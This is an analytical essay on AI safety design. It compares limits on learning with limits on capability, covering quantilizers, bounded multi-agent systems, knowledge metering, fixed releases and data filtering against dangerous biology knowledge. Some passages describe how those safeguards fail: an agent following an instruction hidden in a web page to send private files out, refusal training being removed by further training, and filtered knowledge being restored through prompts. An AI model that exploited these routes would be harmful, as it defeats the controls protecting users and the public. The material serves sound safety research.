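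Astra's weights were the same under both harnesses, so the difference doesn't come from learning in the weights. Anything Astra finds out about a game has to be kept in its notes, retained reasoning or the conversation. Under the Standard harness it depends on its notes, much like Drexler's expert who cannot form new memories. Learning ability is therefore a property of the model together with its memory, so it can differ greatly for the same model in two harnesses.

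There are reasonable arguments for testing with either harness. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and holds that a future AGI should be able to succeed under them. Live Science reports the objection that rival developers can't use the harness behind Astra's top score. But the people who set the human reference could remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so a test that prevents the model from doing the same measures how well it learns with a handicap they did not have. However, ARC Prize can't see the retained reasoning, so outsiders can't check what Astra carried forward.

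Developers can also build knowledge into a harness, and a high score then shows much less about the model. The Decoder describes a test in which Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a handmade harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. That harness supplied part of the solution, which Chollet would count as a prior. A general memory feature supplies no facts about a new game, so the agent has to find them.

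When scores approach 100%, the test also can no longer separate good learners from better ones. On the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human reference on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people. Before the launch, it had expected that models might solve games but need many more actions than people. If that finding is right, the efficiency measure behaves much like a pass-or-fail test of capability.

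### Problems that an agent can ever solve

A model that answers more questions correctly after training may have gained a new capability, or it may do more reliably what it could already do occasionally. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish the two by giving an agent many attempts at each problem. The training they study is reinforcement learning (RL), which here rewards correct answers.

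Let $T$ be the number of times the agent may use a search tool in one attempt, and $k$ the number of attempts. PASS@$(k,T)$ is the probability that at least one of the $k$ attempts succeeds. If the agent makes $n$ attempts and $c$ of them succeed, the estimate is

$$\text{PASS@}(k,T)=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For example, if 2 of 64 attempts succeed, an agent that gets 8 attempts has a 23.6% chance of solving the problem. An agent's *capability boundary* is the set of problems it has a nonzero chance of solving when the number of attempts, $k$, has no limit. Training expands the boundary if the trained agent can solve some problem that the original could not solve in any number of attempts. Training improves efficiency on a problem if both agents can solve it and the trained one is more likely to succeed on a single attempt.

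In 2025, Yue and colleagues applied the same idea to mathematical problems without tools. When given many attempts, models trained by reinforcement learning did no better than the original models, which suggested that training only made existing abilities more reliable. Zhai and colleagues tested whether this also holds for agents that search for information. They trained two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same 200 problems, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitating expert solutions. They then gave every version 64 attempts at each of 300 new problems. Some required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality.

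| Problems (100 of each kind) | Original solves | Imitation solves | RL solves | Gained by RL | Lost by RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the problems with sequential searches, the original model did slightly better than the RL version on a single attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5%. The RL version overtook it at around four attempts and led by 81% to 77% at 64 attempts. Training that only improved reliability should help most on the first attempt, so Zhai and colleagues conclude that this training expanded the capability boundary.

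The evidence for an expansion is weak. The RL version solved five problems that the original did not, and the original solved one that the RL version did not. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance 22% of the time. In mathematics, where the training had no overall effect, each version solved three problems that the other did not. The evidence for a difference between the two trained versions is stronger. The RL version solved nine sequential problems that the imitation version did not, and the imitation version solved only one that the RL version did not. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Imitation also reduced the average number of different search sequences per problem from 40 to about 15, while the RL version averaged about 46.

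The definition also has a difficulty that more data would not remove. A language model that draws its words at random usually gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so the capability boundary, taken literally, includes every problem whose answer the model could write down. The experiment instead measures whether the agent succeeded at least once in 64 attempts. An agent that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64.

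Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to a shift towards strategies the original model already used occasionally. Both versions stopped benefiting from further searches after about two, and the RL version mostly made better use of what it found. This explanation fits a large increase in reliability just as well as a new capability.

### The work needed to acquire a capability

A sharper question is how much work separates a system from a capability it doesn't yet have. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, calls a measure of this *acquisition depth*. One starts with a list of requirements $\Gamma$. Each requirement states a task, the score the finished system must reach, and how much work and extra information it may use on that task. Let $A$ be a process that can produce such a system, for instance a training procedure, and let $a$ be its starting state. In simplified notation, acquisition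 depth is

$$d_{A,a}(s)=w_{A,a}\big(C_\Gamma+s\big),$$

where $w_{A,a}(\lambda)$ is the least work with which $A$ can produce a system that meets the requirements, given at most $\lambda$ symbols of instructions. $C_\Gamma$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs such a system on a fixed reference computer, and $s$ is a small margin. The limit on instructions matters because otherwise someone could simply pass the finished system to $A$. Training data that are available from the start don't count towards this limit, but the work of processing them does.

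For example, a short program can generate a table of perfect chess endgame moves from the rules, so $C_\Gamma$ is small. The program has to run for a long time, so the acquisition depth is high, but looking up a move afterwards takes almost no work. The learner of Raz's switches also needs an answer that is hard to find but easy to use. A model that has already been through general training may need far less work to acquire the same capability than an untrained one.

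Acquisition depth is the least work that would be enough to produce a capability, whereas Singh and colleagues measure agent plasticity by the work a particular learner used. One successful run shows that the depth is no greater than the work done in that run. Showing that it is no smaller would require ruling out every way of producing the capability with less work, which is seldom possible for a language model. The definition therefore clarifies what a test of learning should measure more than it provides such a test.

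### Already there or quickly learned

Suppose ten training examples turn a model that always fails at a task into one that usually succeeds. The examples may have brought out an ability the model already had, or the model may have learned quickly. Both are possible because a model can have a low acquisition depth for a task either by storing nearly the whole solution or by having a very good method of learning.

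One clue is how much information the training could have supplied. If each of Zhai and colleagues' 200 problems came up ten times with eight attempts each, the rewards amounted to 16,000 yes-or-no results, or at most 2 kilobytes. That is far too little to describe how to read English and combine facts from two documents, so most of the ability must have been in the model beforehand. But a program can sometimes derive a great deal from little information by computing, as it can from the short rules of chess. It is therefore safe to conclude that the model already had most of what it needed only when both the information and the computation are small.

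Another clue is how often the model succeeded before training. Sunehag compares two systems that can produce the same correct answer, one with a probability of 1/10 per attempt and the other with 2/5. For a 90% chance of at least one correct answer, the first needs 22 attempts and the second needs 5. Training that turns the first into the second has made an existing ability more reliable. If the original probability were one in a million, however, the same chance of success would take about 2.3 million attempts, and few people would say that the system could do the task. No number of attempts marks a natural boundary, so the claim that a system could already do a task is meaningful only if the tester states how many attempts are allowed.

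Singh and colleagues' chess games include clear cases of improvement from existing knowledge and from experience. At checkpoint 0, Sol chose its moves by hand and lost pieces. At checkpoint 1, it wrote a chess engine for its library, and in a later game the engine chose every move and won. Sol can hardly have learned to program a chess engine from sixteen training games, so much of this gain probably came from using knowledge already in its weights. Later, Sol lost a game after moving its queen to a bad square on the third move, and it added that position to a list of moves to avoid. When the position came up again, the engine played a different move. With the entry removed, the engine repeated the mistake, so this lesson did come from experience, though it helps only in one position.

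Agent plasticity includes gains from experience and gains from the extra computation spent on writing programs. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the two. They suggest giving a model the same amount of computation to revise its library without any feedback from games. If it improved just as much, the experience would not have been necessary, and the test would mainly have measured how well the model uses what it knows.

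A tester can also include facts that nobody could have known in advance. In the game with 1,024 buttons, no model can have the right button stored in its weights, so an agent that presses it every time after ten hints must have learned it. But the agent may have been able to interpret the hints from the start, so a tester could also change the rule for reading them, such as by reversing the meaning of some digits at random. If the agent still needs little more experience than it takes to work out the new rule, a stored solution is unlikely to explain its success.

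## Which limit makes an AI agent safer

Which limit makes an agent safer depends on how well tests predict what it will do after release, in situations that nobody tried. Limiting its capability helps most when nobody can predict its behaviour, because even its worst behaviour will then do little harm. If the tests do predict its behaviour, but only as long as the agent doesn't change, it helps to limit its learning so that the released agent stays the same as the one developers tested.

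### Capable in one domain only

*Bounded AI*, a 2025 proposal, measures each of a system's capabilities separately. Some combinations, such as great skill at both persuasion and long-range planning, might let a system cause a catastrophe that nobody could interrupt. The aim is to build systems that stay below every such combination but are strong enough in one domain to provide much of what people hope for from superintelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is already such a system. It is very useful to biologists and could not cause such a catastrophe by itself.

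The proposal works only if developers can separate useful capabilities from dangerous ones. Its supporters point to language models of early 2025 that answered doctoral-level questions but played noughts and crosses badly, and to people with dyscalculia, who struggle with arithmetic although their general intelligence is unaffected. The evidence from models goes out of date quickly, because a weakness nobody designed may disappear in the next version. In many domains, such as medical research, the useful skills are hard to separate from the dangerous ones. The proposal excludes domains, such as automating AI safety research, where failures could do great damage and people still understand too little to set reliable limits. It leaves open whether a system that starts within the safe range would stay there as it learns.

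*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) proposes combining many narrow agents to get broad capability. One agent might plan, another write code and a third look up information, each with its own limits on data, tools and computation. In an office assistant, no single agent should be able to read private files, read untrusted web pages and send messages to outsiders. An agent that could do all three could follow an instruction hidden in a web page and send the private files to an outsider.

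According to a footnote, "bounded" here refers mainly to capabilities, not to learning ability. This distinction matters in the paper's example, where one chess agent looks up positions in a table of past games and another calculates moves with a chess engine. More games improve only the first agent, and more computing time improves only the second. A developer who caps computing time therefore limits the engine, but the first agent can still improve as its table grows.

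Limiting each agent also doesn't guarantee a limit on the system they form together. Agent A could press only 512 of the 1,024 buttons. If a second agent can press the other 512, and a third sends each task to the right one, the three together can press them all. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that the agent that assigns the tasks could become as powerful as the single large system they want to avoid. They suggest using several such agents, each with a narrow mandate. Their design also gives less general capability for the same computation, which they consider a worthwhile trade-off.

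### Quantilizers

The mathematics of limited capability is clearest for the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced in a 2016 paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem with maximizing by describing an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market. If crashing the market is the most profitable plan, an agent that maximizes profit will crash it.

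A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted behaviour, such as that of human traders. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, then draws at random from the best fraction $q$ of the distribution. Let $\beta(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$, and $p(a)$ the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Actions outside the best fraction get a probability of zero. Those inside keep their relative odds but share a total that has grown from $q$ to 1, so

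$$p(a)\le\frac{\beta(a)}{q}.$$

Now let $c(a)\ge 0$ be any cost of the action, including one that nobody thought of. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \beta(a)\,c(a).$$

With $q=0.01$, the expected cost is therefore at most 100 times that of the base behaviour.

No other agent with this guarantee can be expected to serve the goal better than a quantilizer. The guarantee must hold even for a cost function that is 1 for a single action and 0 for all others, so no action may be more than $1/q$ times as likely as in the base distribution. Within that limit, an agent serves the goal best by giving each action its maximum probability, starting with the highest-ranked, until the probabilities add up to 1, as a quantilizer does.

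Suppose human traders choose at random among 10,000 plans, which earn \$1, \$2 and so on up to \$10,000. The plan that earns the most also crashes the market and does \$1 million of damage to other people.

| Agent | Average profit | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Human traders | \$5,000.50 | \$100 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.1$ | \$9,500.50 | \$1,000 |
| Quantilizer, $q=0.01$ | \$9,950.50 | \$10,000 |
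| Maximizer | \$10,000 | \$1,000,000 |

The quantilizer with $q=0.01$ does exactly 100 times the traders' expected damage, the most the bound allows. Compared with $q=0.1$, it earns \$450 more and does \$9,000 more damage. A designer who knew about the crash would choose the larger $q$, but that designer could also have told the agent not to crash the market. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the general problem that lowering $q$ seems to improve performance until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly, and that it is unclear how to choose $q$ or where a trusted base distribution would come from.

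*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects quantilizers for a different reason: they would probably lose too much performance to be worth using. In the trading example, the quantilizer with $q=0.01$ earns only half a percent less than the maximum profit, because good plans are common. On a harder task, the loss can be severe. If one plan in a million leads to a working drug, this quantilizer finds such a plan at most once in 10,000 attempts. The limit therefore reduces performance most on hard problems, where people most want a very capable agent.

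The factor of 100 also applies only to a single choice. Suppose some harm requires three unusual steps in a row, each with a base probability of 1 in 1,000. Under the base behaviour, this happens once in a billion sequences. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately may take each one with a probability of up to 1 in 10, so the harm can occur once in 1,000 sequences, a million times as often. Choosing a whole plan in one draw limits the increase to a factor of 100 again, but the agent must then decide in advance how to respond to everything it may observe.

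### When the base behaviour changes

A quantilizer keeps its guarantee while learning, as long as it learns only about its goal. The proof holds however the agent ranks the actions, so better estimates of profit leave the bound unchanged. But the proof depends on the base distribution and doesn't establish how safe that distribution is.

Suppose the trading firm retrains its model of ordinary behaviour on the quantilizer's choices. After one round with $q=0.01$, the new base consists of the 100 most profitable plans. The best 1% of those is the single plan that crashes the market, so after two rounds the agent has become a maximizer. Each round stayed within its bound of 100, but the two factors multiply to 10,000 relative to the human traders.

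Learning can also introduce actions that the human traders never took. A quantilizer based on their behaviour would never take these actions. If an updated base gives one of them even a small probability, the old bound no longer covers it, because the traders' probability of taking it was zero and any multiple of zero is zero.

The forum post *when to use quantilization* states an assumption that would justify trusting human behaviour. People defining an agent's goal may forget to mention some failures, but they ought not to leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This assumption is reasonable for experienced traders in a familiar market, but it gives no reason to trust a base the agent has learned in another market or from its own actions.

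*Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds another agent. The guarantee on capability therefore also requires a limit on learning. The agent may learn which actions serve its goal, but something else has to keep the base distribution and the method of choosing fixed.

### Moving learning out of the agent

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (MDL stands for "minimum description length"), Drexler (2015) suggests a way to use highly capable systems without letting them accumulate knowledge freely. He assumes that AI systems can already design better AI systems and that people can't understand how they work inside. He proposes having one of these systems build the smallest system that can still learn a wide range of subjects.

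The smallest learner would lack knowledge such as vocabulary, history and the mass of the electron, because it takes up space and no learner could work it out by reasoning alone. It would probably also lack any detailed plan for acting in the world, because such a plan has to include facts of this kind. Developers would then copy the learner and teach each copy one subject, keeping track of everything they gave it. Drexler calls this *knowledge metering*. A second round of compression could remove whatever these specialists no longer needed, including the ability to learn. Each specialist could start every task from the same stored state, so it would carry nothing over from the previous task.

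The small learner in the middle of this process knows little but can learn a great deal, while the finished specialist is highly competent at one subject and does not need to learn. The riskiest period is probably the teaching, when a system is both highly competent and able to learn a great deal, but this happens under the developers' control and before anyone uses the specialist.

Drexler allows some learning from use. In his example of an engineering service, one specialist proposes designs, others test them, and a curator stores the good ones in a catalogue for later projects. The service improves with experience, but it accumulates only designs.

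Two problems remain. It can be extremely hard to judge what a very intelligent learner might infer from a sample of ordinary knowledge about the world. Legg's results support this, since a short program with enough computing time can work out a great deal that nobody wrote into it. Drexler also acknowledges that his techniques can't ensure safety by themselves, because people could combine safe specialists into an unsafe system, as with the agents that together reached all 1,024 buttons.

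By 2019 Drexler had expanded his distinction between learning and competence into a general account of AI as a set of services. He points out that digital memory makes it easy to separate what a system does during a task from what it learns over many tasks. A component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it communicates with the others. Developers who release fixed versions can also test each new one before anyone depends on it.

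### What a fixed version guarantees

If a fixed agent passes 3,000 randomly chosen test tasks without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1 task in 1,000. This holds for every copy of the agent, now and next year, as long as the tasks keep coming from the same mix. The result is little evidence of how the agent handles deliberate attempts to make it fail, since those are not random draws from the mix. The agent could also still do a lot of harm. If it handles a million tasks a day, nearly 1,000 failures a day would be consistent with the test result.

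Resetting the agent between tasks makes testing much easier. Suppose a delivery robot makes 20 yes-or-no observations on each trip. If it starts every trip in the same state, there are about a million possible histories that could affect its behaviour, and a tester could simulate all of them. If it also remembers the previous trip, there are about 1.1 trillion.

A fixed version still adapts within a task, and it can adapt more during a long one. It also repeats its mistakes. A robot that misjudges one kind of glass door will do so in every building until the next release, whereas a robot that learns might run into the door only once. Keeping the agent fixed also does not remove any dangerous capability that tests reveal. A limit on learning keeps test results valid for longer, but only a limit on capability restricts the harm from whatever the tests missed.

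### Agents that learn after release

Freezing an agent's weights no longer keeps the agent from changing. In Singh and colleagues' chess tests, a developer who tested the agent only with an empty library of notes and programs would have measured a much weaker player than the same agent was 20 rounds later.

Agents can keep learning in three ways, which differ in what they do to the value of earlier tests:

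| What changes | What the earlier tests still cover | How to restore the tested agent |
|---|---|---|
| Notes about users and past tasks | The agent with the notes it had during the tests | Delete the later notes |
| Saved skills, such as programs or instructions | The agent without the new skills, and the skills that testers included | Remove the new skills |
| Weights | The earlier version | Reload the earlier weights |

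One advantage of notes and programs is that people can usually read them. But an instruction that looks harmless can cause trouble when the agent follows it in a new situation, as happened with GPT-5.6 Luna's instruction to itself to play the first legal move on the list. Notes also make copies of an agent diverge. If a thousand robots have the same weights but a year of separate memories, each is a different agent, and testing one gives only indirect evidence about the rest.

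Hyland and colleagues think saved skills make better testing possible. A general model can solve a new problem once, and developers can turn the solution into a narrow skill that other agents reuse. They can then measure how often the skill succeeds, what it costs and how it fails, so each skill in effect becomes a small fixed release. This works only if somebody tests the skill before the agent relies on it. Skills can also interact, so an agent with 20 skills has 190 pairs to check.

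The same paper recommends that specialised models keep training on private data from one person or organisation. Separate models would be less likely to overwrite one skill while learning another. Each would still need retesting after every update, and its developer might not be allowed to see the data it learned from. An agent with narrow permissions would do less damage if an update went wrong, which is a reason to combine continual learning with limits on what the agent can do.

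### Whether limited agents can compete

A safe design does little good if people prefer unrestricted agents, and the writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they will. A *tool AI* only calculates, and people decide what to do with the results. Branwen's economic argument is that people slow these decisions down. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI can at most double the speed. People also make mistakes. In chess matches between teams that each combined people and computers, by around 2007 more and more wins came from human errors, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

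Branwen also argues that acting makes a system better at learning. Suppose a machine overheats above one of 1,024 possible settings. An agent that chooses each test after seeing the last result can halve the range every time and find the limit in 10 tests. Someone who must choose all the tests in advance needs 1,023 to be sure of finding it. A system can similarly choose which data to train on and how long to think about each question.

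Branwen adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can decline to act and report its answer instead. In the terms used for regret, the agent's policy class contains the tool's, so its approximation error can't be larger. But the agent may have to learn when acting helps, and a larger class can mean more estimation error. Branwen allows for this by assuming enough data and a long enough horizon for exploration to be worthwhile. The proof covers only performance, not whether buyers or regulators will accept the risk.

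Drexler considers the practical incentives to build general, self-improving agents surprisingly weak. People want particular services, such as a translation or a spacecraft design, and no single service requires every capability. Developers can provide new services by building new systems, so they do not need one agent that improves itself. Drexler also argues that competition favours narrow systems, because a component under pressure to be fast and cheap has no resources to spare for anything outside its task. He still expects somebody to build general agents unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want it done.

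The two arguments overlap less than they seem to, because Branwen argues mainly against systems that can't act, while Drexler's services include agents that act within limits. They differ over whether an agent that learns as it works will beat one that waits for the next release. That probably depends on how widely the relevant facts apply and how long they stay true. Pooling the experience of a thousand robots teaches them about glass doors much faster than any one robot could learn alone. But if the lift in one building is out of order for a week, a robot that doesn't know this might lose five minutes on each of its 20 daily trips.

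| The robot's memory | Time lost in the week |
|---|---|
| Reset after every trip | 700 minutes |
| Reset every night | 35 minutes |
| Never reset | 5 minutes |

A new release would come too late to help, so the pressure Branwen describes is strong here. Yet a memory that lasts only a day achieves about 96% of the possible saving. In cases like this, developers can reset the agent to a tested state every night and keep most of the benefit of learning on the job. The reset would lose more of that benefit if facts stayed useful for months.

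### Removing knowledge and slowing its return

A developer may want a model to help with biology but not with biological weapons. Training the model to refuse questions about weapons leaves the knowledge in its weights, so anyone who can train it further may quickly get it to answer them. Removing the knowledge is safer, but only until the model relearns it.

If a model lacks $M$ units of the knowledge a capability requires and learns $r$ units per day of training, it recovers the capability after roughly $M/r$ days. With $M=1{,}000$ and $r=10$, this takes 100 days. If the developer has only suppressed the knowledge, so that just 20 units are actually missing, recovery takes two days. A model that learns ten times as fast recovers all 1,000 units in 10 days. The protection therefore depends on both limits, and removing the same knowledge protects less as models learn faster.

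In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data would make models slow to learn it later. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. In one version of the filter, a list of technical terms flagged suspicious documents and a classifier then examined them. The researchers then trained the finished models, as an attacker might, on text related to biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

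The filtered models resisted this retraining substantially, more than ten times as well as models given existing safeguards after ordinary training. Earlier safeguards of that kind had seldom lasted more than a few dozen retraining steps. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models were small compared with leading systems, and the tests measured knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to make a weapon.

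Two later studies used harmless subjects as stand-ins for dangerous ones. In December 2025, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues described a training method that confines chosen knowledge to one part of a network so that developers can delete that part later. When they used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the model needed seven times as many retraining steps to relearn the subject as a model whose biology knowledge had been removed after training by a standard method. In January 2026, Rathi and Radford reported that filtering individual tokens of medical text worked better than filtering whole documents, and that the effect grew with model size. For their largest models, token filtering had the same effect as cutting the computation spent on learning medicine by a factor of 7,000.

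But O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, for example in search results. An agent with web access could therefore find in minutes the knowledge that thousands of steps of training had failed to restore to the weights. A company that runs the model on its own computers can control what the agent reads and erase its notes after each task. It cannot do either once other people have downloaded the weights, so anyone can get around the filtering of an open model by giving it the right text.
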